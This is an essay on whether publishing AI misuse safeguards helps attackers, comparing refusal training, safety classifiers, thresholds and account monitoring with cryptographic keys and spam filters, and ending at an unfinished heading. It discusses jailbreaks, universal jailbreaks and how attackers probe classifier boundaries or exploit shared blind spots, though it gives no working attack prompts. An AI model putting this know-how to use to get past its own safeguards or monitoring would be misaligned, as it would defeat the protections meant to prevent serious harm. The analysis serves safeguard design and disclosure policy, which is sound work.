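# Does Publishing AI Misuse Safeguards Help Attackers Defeat Them?

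## What misuse safeguards are and what can be published about them

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to do serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into computer systems. Companies that sell access to large language models (programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer written requests) combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate AI systems that check users' messages and the model's answers, limit who may use the riskiest capabilities, and watch accounts for signs of abuse.

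Developers also have to decide how much of this to make public. Publishing a safeguard lets other companies copy it and outside researchers test it, but may also show attackers its weak points. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what the developer publishes, which in turn depends on how the safeguards work.

### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In the next stage, called post-training, its developer trains it on examples of the behaviour it should show, including harmful requests paired with refusals.

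There is more than one way to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared training on plain examples, training on examples that include reasoning for the decision to answer or refuse, and preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the three fairly small models they tested, the choice of method changed how the model computes a refusal internally. No method achieved all three of their goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that a developer can correct with small edits. Nguyen and colleagues caution against treating refusal training as a solved defence.

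*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) calls refusal training brittle because it focuses on when to refuse and teaches the model little about what makes an answer unsafe. A model trained this way handles openly malicious requests well but can fail when the user hides the purpose. OpenAI's alternative, which it built into GPT-5, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, so the model judges whether its answer is safe. OpenAI reported better safety on dual-use requests, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful end, and about the same safety on plainly malicious ones. Under both approaches, the safeguard is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

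### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it guards, that scores requests or answers for harmfulness and blocks those that score too high. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described in some detail how it builds its classifiers. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language about forbidden and allowed content. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the allowed content includes school chemistry and the uses of common medicines. Without the rules about allowed content, the classifier blocks too many harmless requests.

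The researchers then give these rules to a language model that has had no refusal training and have it write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translate and reword these examples for variety, add examples that imitate known attacks, and mix in a large amount of ordinary harmless text. The result is a labelled set of synthetic training data.

From this data they train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), uses the tokens so far to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A cut is final, so whether an answer gets through depends on its highest estimate, not its latest one. The researchers therefore shifted gradually during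 training from scoring each token's estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

The threshold settles how cautious the system is. A lower one catches more misuse and also produces more false positives, harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying under fixed limits on false positives. One such limit allowed at most a 0.5% rise in wrongly blocked conversations of several turns from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. The stakes are large: their early prototype, which they tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, whereas a later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. (The later version covered chemical weapons alone, so the gain is not all due to better tuning.)

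Developers repeat these steps as they learn. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It later rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. When this classifier fires, a less capable model answers the user instead of the user getting a refusal. In Anthropic's tests, these switches fell by about 85% after the update.

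### Access controls and monitoring

A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, may send the same request as a criminal. Developers often can't tell the two apart from the text alone, so they also consider who is asking. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life sciences professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

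In monitoring, the developer looks for abuse in past use and acts against the account. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, ChatGPT removes a conversation flagged for sexual material involving children and suspends the user for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to a closed account and a report to the police.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a layered defence that combines training, blocking, monitoring and sandboxes, which are closed environments that contain a model during research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also includes measures that keep a model from having dangerous knowledge, such as filtering its training data. No layer has to be perfect if the others catch what it misses. For example, an attacker who works out how to get past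 a classifier can still lose their account.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks get one minor answer, and others get answers across a whole subject. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets detailed, specific information on the vast majority of queries in a domain, effectively turning the model into one without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, uses a slightly looser definition that refers to a majority of target queries. Both teams test against a short fixed list of questions, ten in the earlier work and eight in the later, so a claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak means that nobody found one that covered the list.

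Such jailbreaks occur in leading models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

A jailbreak's breadth matters most where the harm takes many steps. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs right answers at every stage and usually cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. With a narrow jailbreak, this person gets past one step and has to start again at the next. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which all N steps of a process must succeed. They assume that a person completes each step with probability 0.95 given a fully detailed answer and 0.5 given half the detail. Someone using an unguarded model then finishes with probability 0.95 to the power N. For the guarded model, they take their most successful red teamer (a person who attacks a system with its owner's permission to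 find its weaknesses) and assume a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half detail at each step. That gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77, per step.

Over ten steps, a user of an unguarded model succeeds about 60% of the time and an attacker using the guarded model about 7%. Over fifty steps, the researchers estimate that safeguards typically reduce the chance of success around a hundred thousandfold. A universal jailbreak that restores full detail eliminates this difference because it returns the chance of success at every step to 95%.

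This illustration from Sharma and colleagues is rough. Real steps depend on each other, and a person can recover from a mistake by asking a follow-up question, so the model probably overstates how well the safeguard works. On the other hand, the 60% comes from the best performer among more than a hundred participants, who also got feedback that no real attacker would get.

### Five levels of disclosure

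What a developer can publish about a safeguard falls roughly into five levels.

Level 1 is what the safeguard blocks. Anthropic has published a list for the classifiers that guard against misuse of Fable 5 for hacking. The list sorts cybersecurity tasks into four categories, from prohibited to benign.

Level 2 is how the safeguard is built. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system. The first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. The first can raise many false alarms because the second checks the exchanges it flags. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal signals, so it takes almost no compute to run. An engineer elsewhere could build something comparable from such a description without seeing Anthropic's rules.

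Level 3 covers how the safeguard performed in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, shows how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds against each of 54 models. For chemical weapons, the rate is 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Developers also publish results. Cunningham and colleagues report on more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the success rate of attacks meant to extract a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. OpenAI ran that evaluation internally, so the figure deserves less weight than one from an outside evaluator.

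Test results can help an attacker even though they contain no instructions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports running the same attacks against four leading models and finding hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. An attacker can use a ranking that names the models to pick the easiest target.

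Level 4 covers the working details, meaning the full rules, the training data and the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues published some of this. They printed the constitution for their chemical-weapons classifiers (both the harmful and the harmless list), the procedure for choosing thresholds, and some practical tips for reproducing the work. They say they left out "certain details to preserve system security". The prototype that their red teamers attacked used a different constitution from the printed one.

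Level 5 is code and weights. Nguyen and colleagues released both for the models they had trained to refuse. Anyone can now run those models, inspect their internals and try attacks on them for as long as they like, without risking an account ban.

A company does not have to disclose the levels in order. It can publish test results and keep the design private, and a single paper can cover several levels, as *Constitutional Classifiers* does.

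### The question

For each level, the questions are whether publication makes safeguards easier to bypass than they would otherwise be and, if so, whether that harm outweighs the benefit to defenders.

Let C₀ be the difficulty of a bypass for an attacker, in time, money, skill and the risk of being caught, if the developer publishes nothing, and let C₁ be the difficulty after publication. The harm from publication is C₀ − C₁, which is zero if attackers would have learned the same things by sending requests and observing the responses. Comparing C₁ with the difficulty for someone who knows nothing at all would overstate the harm.

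Researchers have ways to estimate how difficult it is to bypass safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues count the hours that red teamers need to find a jailbreak and the number of serious weaknesses per thousand queries. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that a jailbreak gets zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes heavy spending or special access, and three if anyone can look it up. The scale also rates how many kinds of attack the jailbreak opens up and how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. This last rating matters because an easier bypass does little damage if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

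The gain to defenders is harder to measure in the same units. Other companies can copy a design instead of inventing their own. The developer also benefits when an outsider finds a weakness and the developer repairs it, in which case publication can end up making the safeguard harder to bypass. So whether publication helps attackers may depend on whether the effect is measured a week or a year later.

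Publishing a safeguard is a separate question from releasing a model's weights, though people often confuse the two. Someone who downloads a model can run it with no classifier, account checks or monitoring, so the only protection left is what training put into the model. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, quoted in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, says companies that host such models themselves want to know that the model "has reasonable alignment built in". Publishing a classifier's rules does not remove the classifier, account checks or monitoring, because the guarded model stays on the developer's servers. A developer could even release the classifier's own weights and keep the model closed. Refusal training can't be released separately in this way because it is part of the model, so level 5 means releasing both.

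Research on dangerous capabilities differs from research on safeguards. When Anthropic states that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, an attacker learns that the model is worth attacking but nothing about how to get past its classifiers. Capability studies can be hazardous if they spell out the dangerous knowledge. A paper on a safeguard can mostly avoid this. Sharma and colleagues, for example, gave their red teamers target questions chosen so that the answers would not be hazardous to spread.

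## Security through obscurity, and whether an AI safeguard has a secret key

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works to keep it safe. Computer security specialists have argued against it for decades, and their argument seems to imply that a good AI safeguard should still work after its developer publishes it. But the argument began in cryptography, where a system has a key that stays secret even when everything else is public. It is less clear what serves as the key in an AI safeguard.

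### From army ciphers to computer systems

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements, in *La cryptographie militaire*, for a cipher that a whole army could use indefinitely. He was appalled that French experts recommended ciphers that a practised codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He wrote that an army's cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory. It must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without trouble. Its users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The cipher must also suit the telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use.

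Cryptographers now call the secrecy requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. Its usual modern form is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret such as a word or number that determines how the cipher scrambles a message.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, code dictionaries and machines that an army issues to its officers. Officers carry this equipment into battle, so if many of them had it, the enemy could capture a copy in any engagement, even if no clerk took a bribe. He therefore rejected the code dictionary that the French army was using. He wanted the army to adopt a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

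Kerckhoffs thought a cipher should hold out for longer than the three or four hours that some of his contemporaries considered enough. They reasoned that orders go out of date quickly and users can always change the key. He replied that a message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it stays sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who solves one message can at once read every other message in the same key. He agreed that users must be able to change the key, but he warned against counting on it during a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe argue in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement that keys be changeable. This requirement matters for AI safeguards because a secret that nobody can replace protects a system only until it leaks.

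In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon put the idea into mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key, together with the probability that the sender picks each key. The sender uses the chosen key's transformation to turn a message into a cryptogram, and the receiver, who also knows the key, reverses it to recover the message. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, meaning all the transformations and their probabilities, but doesn't know which key the sender picked.

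Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which system they are facing, and he gave two answers. First, an unknown design can count as part of the key, so a codebreaker who is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message can assign a probability to each type and carry on. Second, he called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. By his definition, a system with only one key has no secrecy, since the enemy can apply the one inverse transformation, so all the protection comes from the other keys the sender might have chosen.

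Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea to computers in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which recommends open design as one of eight design principles. A protection mechanism, they write, should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. They add that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

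*Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) makes a narrower argument against hiding known weaknesses and forbidding people to discuss them. Hackers gain status by sharing security holes, so knowledge of a hole spreads quickly among them, while defenders who keep quiet leave other defenders uninformed. Bellovin and Bush's example is a weakness in the domain name system, the internet's address book. They believe that attackers knew about it long before most defenders did, and that this probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system. They nonetheless supported giving a manufacturer short, reasonable early warning before publication. The document carried little official weight because Bellovin and Bush submitted it as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, and it expired as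 a draft.

### Two claims in one slogan

People use the slogan "no security through obscurity" to mean either that secrecy must not be a system's main protection or that secrecy adds nothing. The writers above support the first claim, and several people who hold it explicitly reject the second.

Saltzer and Schroeder report in a footnote that people generally accept that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but that some, especially those used to military security, would still keep the design secret. A secret design can make a break-in much harder, above all by raising the attacker's risk of detection. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* reproduces a similar remark. The remark's author had heard from a former official of the US National Security Agency that the agency's computer security centre assumed that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. The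 author says designers should plan for that, but that there is nothing wrong with also trying to keep the design secret. When the British attacked the German Enigma cipher machine, one of their obstacles was that they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

Eugene Spafford helped to popularise the slogan in the early 1990s and later objected to how people use it. In *Security Through Obscurity*, a post for Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS, he writes that security should make attacks take more work and make defenders more likely to notice them. Secrecy helps with both, because an attacker who doesn't know the design has to probe the system, and the defender can watch for probing. He thinks that most computer systems already benefit from obscurity, since they contain flaws that no attacker has found yet. He sees a problem when an owner learns of a flaw and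 tries to keep it secret indefinitely, or relies on secrecy as the primary protection.

The slogan's early use fits this narrower reading. According to the glossary entry for *security through obscurity*, hackers used the term to mock operating system vendors for ignoring known security holes and hoping nobody would find or use them. A developer that tests a safeguard, fixes the flaws it finds and then withholds the details is not ignoring known holes.

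Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this history to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They defend transparency but concede that the intuition behind secrecy is technically correct. Keeping quiet about how a system works, in addition to giving it the best available protections, may well make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. But they argue that in practice, teams that rely on secrecy usually get a false sense of security, and that decades of experience suggest closed systems end up less robust. They add that security by transparency is a way of reasoning about what to reveal to whom and does not require developers to publish every detail.

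Their paper is about AI transparency in general, including bias and copyright, so it doesn't settle the case of misuse safeguards, but it does list ways AI differs from ordinary computer security. A conventional system's design can be public while the data passing through it stay private, but a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data, so nobody can fully analyse the design while those data stay hidden, and they may include personal information. A flaw in a model can also affect many groups with conflicting interests (the developer, the owners of the data, the people the data describe), which makes it hard to decide whom to warn first. Hall and colleagues also expect the compromises between competing goals to be harder than in conventional security, with more accidental side effects. The difference most relevant to safeguards is that attackers who know the metric a system is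 trained to optimise may learn to satisfy it without doing what it stands for.

### What a key has that a design lacks

Kerckhoffs and his successors could publish the design because the key remained secret. Three properties of a cryptographic key make this possible. It is small, so few people need to hold it and they can guard it closely. It is easy to replace, so a leak does not destroy the system. And ordinary use does not reveal it, so an enemy can intercept many messages without learning it.

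That last property is a matter of degree. Shannon showed that each intercepted letter narrows down the possible keys. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps every letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. He estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough for an enemy with unlimited time to narrow these to essentially one solution. In practice, a good cipher's key stays secret because finding that solution takes too much work.

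A key also lets the defender calculate the risk. In a comment on Spafford's post, hosted by CERIAS, the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that one can work out the odds of someone guessing a randomly chosen key, but has no hope of doing so for a design. Counting the design as part of the key, as Shannon does, doesn't solve this problem, because his method needs a probability for each possible design, and a developer has no reliable way to find those probabilities.

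### Five candidates

An AI developer could try to keep five parts of a safeguard secret, as an army does with its keys. The table shows how each part compares on the three properties.

| Part of the safeguard | Small? | Cheap to replace? | Hidden in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal behaviour | No | No | No |
| Classifier's constitution | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Classifier's weights | No | Partly | Mostly |
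| Classifier's threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Account monitoring | Varies | Mostly | Mostly |

Refusal behaviour is the worst candidate for a secret key. It is spread through the model's weights, a developer can change it substantially only by retraining the model, and anyone can observe it by asking a forbidden question. Nguyen and colleagues found that different training methods lead a model to compute its refusals differently, so a developer could in principle replace the internal mechanism. But users would still see much the same refusals, and anyone who downloads an open-weights model can also inspect the mechanism.

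The constitution, the classifier's written rules, is short enough to guard like a key. But replacing it is far more work than picking a new password, because the developer must also retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology safeguards.

A bigger problem is that the developer cannot choose a constitution at random. A cipher's key can be chosen that way, so an enemy has no reason to guess one key before another. But any constitution that guards against chemical weapons has to forbid roughly the same things, and someone who knows the subject could write down much of the list without seeing it. The finer boundaries, such as where school chemistry ends and weapons chemistry begins, are harder to guess. Attackers can learn a little about them from each request that is blocked or answered, much as they can learn about a cipher's key from an intercepted message. Tests of probing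 examine how much attackers can learn this way.

A classifier's weights are much larger than a key, but nobody has to memorise them, and a company that runs its own classifier can keep them on its servers. A single answer from the classifier reveals very little about them. Keeping the weights secret also helps defend the classifier, because an attacker without a copy has to send requests to the company, which may notice.

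Even so, weights are not much like a key. An enemy needs the key to read messages encrypted with a good cipher, but an attacker can get past a classifier without learning its weights, by finding just one wording that it misjudges. Retraining on the same data gives the developer new weights, but the new classifier may misjudge the same wordings.

The linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues use is far smaller than a full classifier, but someone who obtained it would have little use for it unless they could also read the guarded model's internal signals.

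**The threshold** is a single number that the developer can change in moments, so it is smaller and easier to replace than the other four. But the developer cannot pick it at random like a key, because only a narrow range of settings keeps both false positives and missed misuse acceptably low.

Learning the threshold would not help an attacker much either. The threshold is useless without the classifier's scores, which users normally don't see, and an attacker who did see the scores could soon estimate it by watching which requests the system blocked. An attacker who learns that a classifier blocks at 0.6 still has to find a harmful request that scores lower, whereas someone who steals a cipher's key can read every message encrypted with it.

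**Account monitoring.** *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit works only once, because after someone falls in, everyone else walks around it and survivors can tell others where it is. An intruder can pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there.

Refusals and blocks are like the pit, because the attacker finds out immediately. Monitoring is more like the camera, because the attacker learns about it only when the developer closes the account, possibly much later, and the closure does not show which of many requests caused it. The developer can also change which patterns it looks for without retraining the main model. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a colleague's related suggestion to leave apparent flaws in a system on purpose and secretly watch who tries to use them.

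Monitoring is the safeguard most like a secret key, mainly because it can stay secret while in use, but it is still not equivalent to one. Swire notes that attackers can infer that a camera exists if the defender later publishes the pictures. A suspension soon after a violation similarly suggests that the developer is monitoring the account, and an attacker with many accounts could compare which ones the developer closes. Monitoring also cannot take back an answer that the model has already given.

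None of the five fully matches a secret key, because a key belongs to an authorised person. A cipher gives access only to whoever holds the key. A safety classifier has to treat a stranger's harmless question differently from the same stranger's harmful one, and no secret distinguishes the two requests. The credentials for a verified-access programme are real keys in this sense, but they only control who may use the more permissive model. The public version still has to screen requests by their content.

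Developers could try to give classifiers something closer to a key by training several with different rules and thresholds and switching between them unpredictably. Swire suggests that a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones at random makes every attack a first attack, because attackers can't rely on what they learned from earlier ones. But the classifiers would all have to catch the same harmful requests, so they may share blind spots, and a method that exploits a shared one would work against all of them.

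### Spam and fraud filters

A safety classifier is more like a spam filter than a cipher. A spam filter gives each message a score and blocks those above a cut-off. A stricter cut-off stops more junk but also blocks more genuine mail, and honest senders have no key to distinguish them from spammers. A card company's fraud system scores payments in a similar way. The operators of these systems commonly keep their exact rules and cut-offs secret, because a spammer who could read them could rewrite a message until it passed.

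This is a problem for the slogan, and also for one argument in Hall and colleagues. They apply Goodhart's law, the saying in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to the metrics behind AI systems, including the guardrails that developers add afterwards. They write that, as far as they know, the possibility that publishing a system's details could by itself make the system less useful "does not have a good analogue in security research". Spam and fraud filtering looks like a good analogue in security practice, so AI developers who withhold a classifier's details have more precedent than the paper suggests.

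Secrecy in filtering also has drawbacks. Hall and colleagues argue that anyone who analyses a system without its metrics is likely to misunderstand or miss significant parts of it, and they point out that questions about bias are partly questions about metrics. They also describe growing calls for a right to know how automated systems reach decisions that affect people's lives. Such a right would matter to someone whose bank freezes their account because of a fraud score. A biologist whom an AI classifier keeps blocking, and who cannot find out why, is in a similar position.

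Some filters are public. SpamAssassin, a widely used free spam filter, has published code and rules, including the score that each rule contributes. But an organisation that runs it can also train it on its own mail and choose its own cut-off, so a spammer who has read all the rules still can't be sure how a particular server will score a message. The public part lets anyone check and improve the filter, and the part that each server learns works a little like a key. Safety classifiers have less of this advantage, because a few large developers each run the same system for millions of users. A method that gets past a developer's system for one user therefore works for all of them.

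Spam filters can also tolerate some failures. If one unwanted message in a hundred gets through, the recipient deletes it and the operator updates the filter. A safeguard against weapons has to stop far fewer people, but any one of them who succeeds could do serious harm. An extra obstacle is worth more when the harm is worse, which favours keeping the details private. But a determined attacker may well overcome an obstacle that only slows people down, so the developer needs a safeguard that would still work if the details got out.

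### From Kerckhoffs to publication

The argument that takes Kerckhoffs's principle as a reason to publish AI safeguards has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A safeguard should hold even against attackers who know how it works.
2. Attackers will sooner or later find out how it works.
3. So keeping it secret gives little protection.
4. Publishing it lets outsiders find its weaknesses, which makes it stronger.
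5. So developers should publish how their safeguards work.

One objection to the first premise is that Kerckhoffs allowed the enemy to know everything except the key, and an AI safeguard has no key. If its developer publishes everything, nothing about it remains secret. In Shannon's terms it is then a system with only one possible key, which protects nothing. But Shannon was describing systems that protect by hiding a message, and a safeguard may protect in another way. Swire's example is a high wall, which attackers can see from far away and still can't climb. A classifier that recognised every harmful request would also protect without secrecy. No one has built one, so the premise makes more sense as a goal for design and testing. A developer should test its safeguard against red teamers who know the details, since a test against uninformed ones would overstate its strength. This does not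 imply that the developer should publish those details.

The second premise is weaker for AI than for armies. Kerckhoffs worried about equipment that an enemy could capture, and Saltzer and Schroeder about widely distributed systems, whereas a hosted classifier stays on the company's own computers. But people leave companies, documents leak, and attackers can infer part of a classifier's behaviour from its responses. Attackers are likely to learn general features in these ways, such as whether a classifier checks answers as well as requests. They are less likely to learn exact weights or the signals that trigger a review of an account. The premise holds almost completely for the refusal training in open-weights models.

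Spafford's argument is the natural objection to the third premise, since even a secret that will eventually come out can slow attackers down and expose them while they search. But nobody knows how long the delay will be. Felten's point applies here, because a developer that can't calculate how much protection a hidden design provides can't safely treat that protection as a reason to accept a weaker safeguard. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but a poor reason to give it up, because the benefit may still be large.

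Most of the support for the fourth premise comes from the history of cryptography. Hall and colleagues describe how the US standards agency NIST selects ciphers through multi-round competitions, in which designers must publish a full description of every candidate and cryptographers across the field try to break it. Companies then use the winners, even in products whose design they otherwise keep secret.

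But open scrutiny does not always lead to a strong system. Hall and colleagues also describe the history of anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from data about people. Organisations published supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, and researchers then showed how to identify individuals in them. After years of such work, no technique had provided perfect anonymity under scrutiny. A defender of publication can answer that the scrutiny was still worthwhile. People had voiced doubts earlier, but it took demonstrated attacks to persuade organisations to release data more carefully, and the research led to better definitions of what a technique does and does not guarantee. Open study of AI safeguards could likewise clarify what they fail to stop, which would help developers decide what a model should be able to do. However, the organisations could not take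 back the records they had already published, and a developer that publishes a safeguard's working details can't withdraw them either.

The fourth premise also assumes that somebody checks the safeguard and that somebody acts on the findings. Hall and colleagues cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's view that open source code improves security only if people actually study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. A safeguard that few outsiders examine, or whose developer needs months to repair it, could become easier to attack after publication without becoming any stronger. Even if all four premises hold, they support publishing to people who will test the safeguard and report what they find, not necessarily to everyone. Justifying general publication requires comparing what defenders gain with what attackers gain, which models of the harms and benefits of disclosure try to do.

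## When a disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Computer security specialists say there is no security through obscurity, which implies that disclosure helps security, while the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" implies that it hurts. In a 2004 article, Peter Swire pointed out that it cannot do both. He suggested asking how much a given disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It can help attackers by tipping them off to a weakness they would have missed, and defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem.

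### Software and minefields

According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire identified four cases. His standard example of a disclosure that helps defenders a lot and attackers little is open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Disclosing military secrets, such as a map of a minefield, does the opposite. When organisations warn each other about current threats, the disclosure helps both sides a lot. Disclosing information that is already public helps neither side much.

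Software and minefields differ mainly in how many times an attacker can try. A minefield, like the hidden pit, works best against a first attempt. An attacker can buy a copy of a widely sold program and attack it cheaply until something works, so hiding the design protects it only for a while.

The value of disclosure also depends on who the defenders are. An army knows its own soldiers and can order them to change their defences, so it gains little from public disclosure. Disclosure helps more when many outsiders depend on a system, no one can inform them without also informing attackers, and no one has the authority to make them all install a fix.

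In protecting its own model, an AI developer resembles an army, because it runs its own classifier and can instruct its own engineers. The software case fits the industry as a whole better, because the developer has no authority over the other companies that need similar safeguards and may not know who they all are. Publishing a safeguard can therefore weaken the developer's own model while strengthening the models of several other companies.

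Attackers can't test attacks as freely on a hosted model as on a program on their own computer. When Swire presented his article on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004), who worked at Immunity, objected that computer and physical security are not comparable. He argued that a person notices a stolen chair but may never learn that someone has hacked their computer, and that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied, in a passage that Aitel quoted, that the second point isn't true when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. That describes a hosted AI model fairly well, since the developer receives every request and can close the account. But Aitel's first objection still applies, because a developer that doesn't notice a successful jailbreak can't learn from it.

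In Swire's model, the variable L is how much an attacker learns from each attack. It is high for the hidden pit and low for the hidden camera. The model only ranks such quantities as high or low, which is why Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a sympathetic review, calls it "semi-mathematical". With only these ranks, we can't tell which side gains more when a disclosure helps both a good deal.

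### When openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used the mathematics of software testing in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) to argue that, under ideal conditions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

He starts from the premise that testers find the obvious flaws first. If each flaw i has its own rate of discovery, Eᵢ, the chance that it remains hidden after t tests is e^(−Eᵢt). In a large program whose owner fixes each flaw on discovery, the chance that the next test exposes a flaw is then roughly K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality, so doubling the testing halves the failure rate. Software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of testing.

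Suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes each flaw λ times harder to find. If only the attackers lack the code, their chance of success per test drops to K/(λt). But if the owner's testers also lacked it, they did only 1/λ as much effective testing, which leaves λ times as much for an attacker to find. The two effects cancel, and the attacker's chance is K/t again.

Anderson's follow-up, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, illustrates this with flaws that become five times harder to find. A flaw that took ten minutes to discover now takes almost an hour. Testers remove fewer flaws, but the remaining ones are also harder for attackers to find, so 10,000 hours of testing still gives about 10,000 hours between failures.

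Anderson's result that open systems are no better than closed ones holds only under certain conditions, though some readers took it as a general claim. The system must have enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent of one another, testers must find them at random, and the owner must fix each one immediately. Anderson thought such theorems were useful because they identify the conditions that matter. He compared his with a theorem about auctions, which holds that under ideal conditions every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue. In practice, governments earned very different sums from selling mobile phone licences under slightly different rules.

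Few owners meet the repair condition. According to Anderson, IBM did not fix flaws in its mainframe operating systems until customers had reported them eight times. His own team once gave a company nine months to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. Most network attacks at the time used published flaws that vendors had already patched, because many users had not installed the patches. In Anderson's model, any delay in repair after publication favours the attacker. A later section covers how long AI developers need for repairs.

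Flaws are also often related. Banks protect cash machine PINs with special processors, which had an obscure design and attracted little attention for some twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Related flaws can also help defenders. When one type of programming error accounted for most reported weaknesses in operating systems, researchers built tools against the whole type. A universal jailbreak is a related flaw because one method works on most harmful requests in a domain. Publication could lead attackers to such a method, or lead the developer to train against the whole family.

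Anderson considered a harder case for defenders, in which a system has a million flaws and each would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and so has about one chance in a thousand of having removed the flaw that the attacker finds. Anderson adds what he calls a disturbing conclusion from the security researcher Eric Rescorla. If flaws really are this numerous and unrelated, repairing them barely makes a system harder to attack, while disclosing them makes every unrepaired copy trivial to attack.

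A safety classifier may be in this position. People can phrase a harmful request in almost unlimited ways, and correcting one wording may do little about the rest. How much it helps depends on how many related wordings the classifier learns to catch from each retraining example. Rescorla's point about unrepaired copies applies less to a hosted classifier, because the developer updates the only copy. It applies fully to companies that have copied the published design and are slower to update their own.

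### Publishing a known weakness

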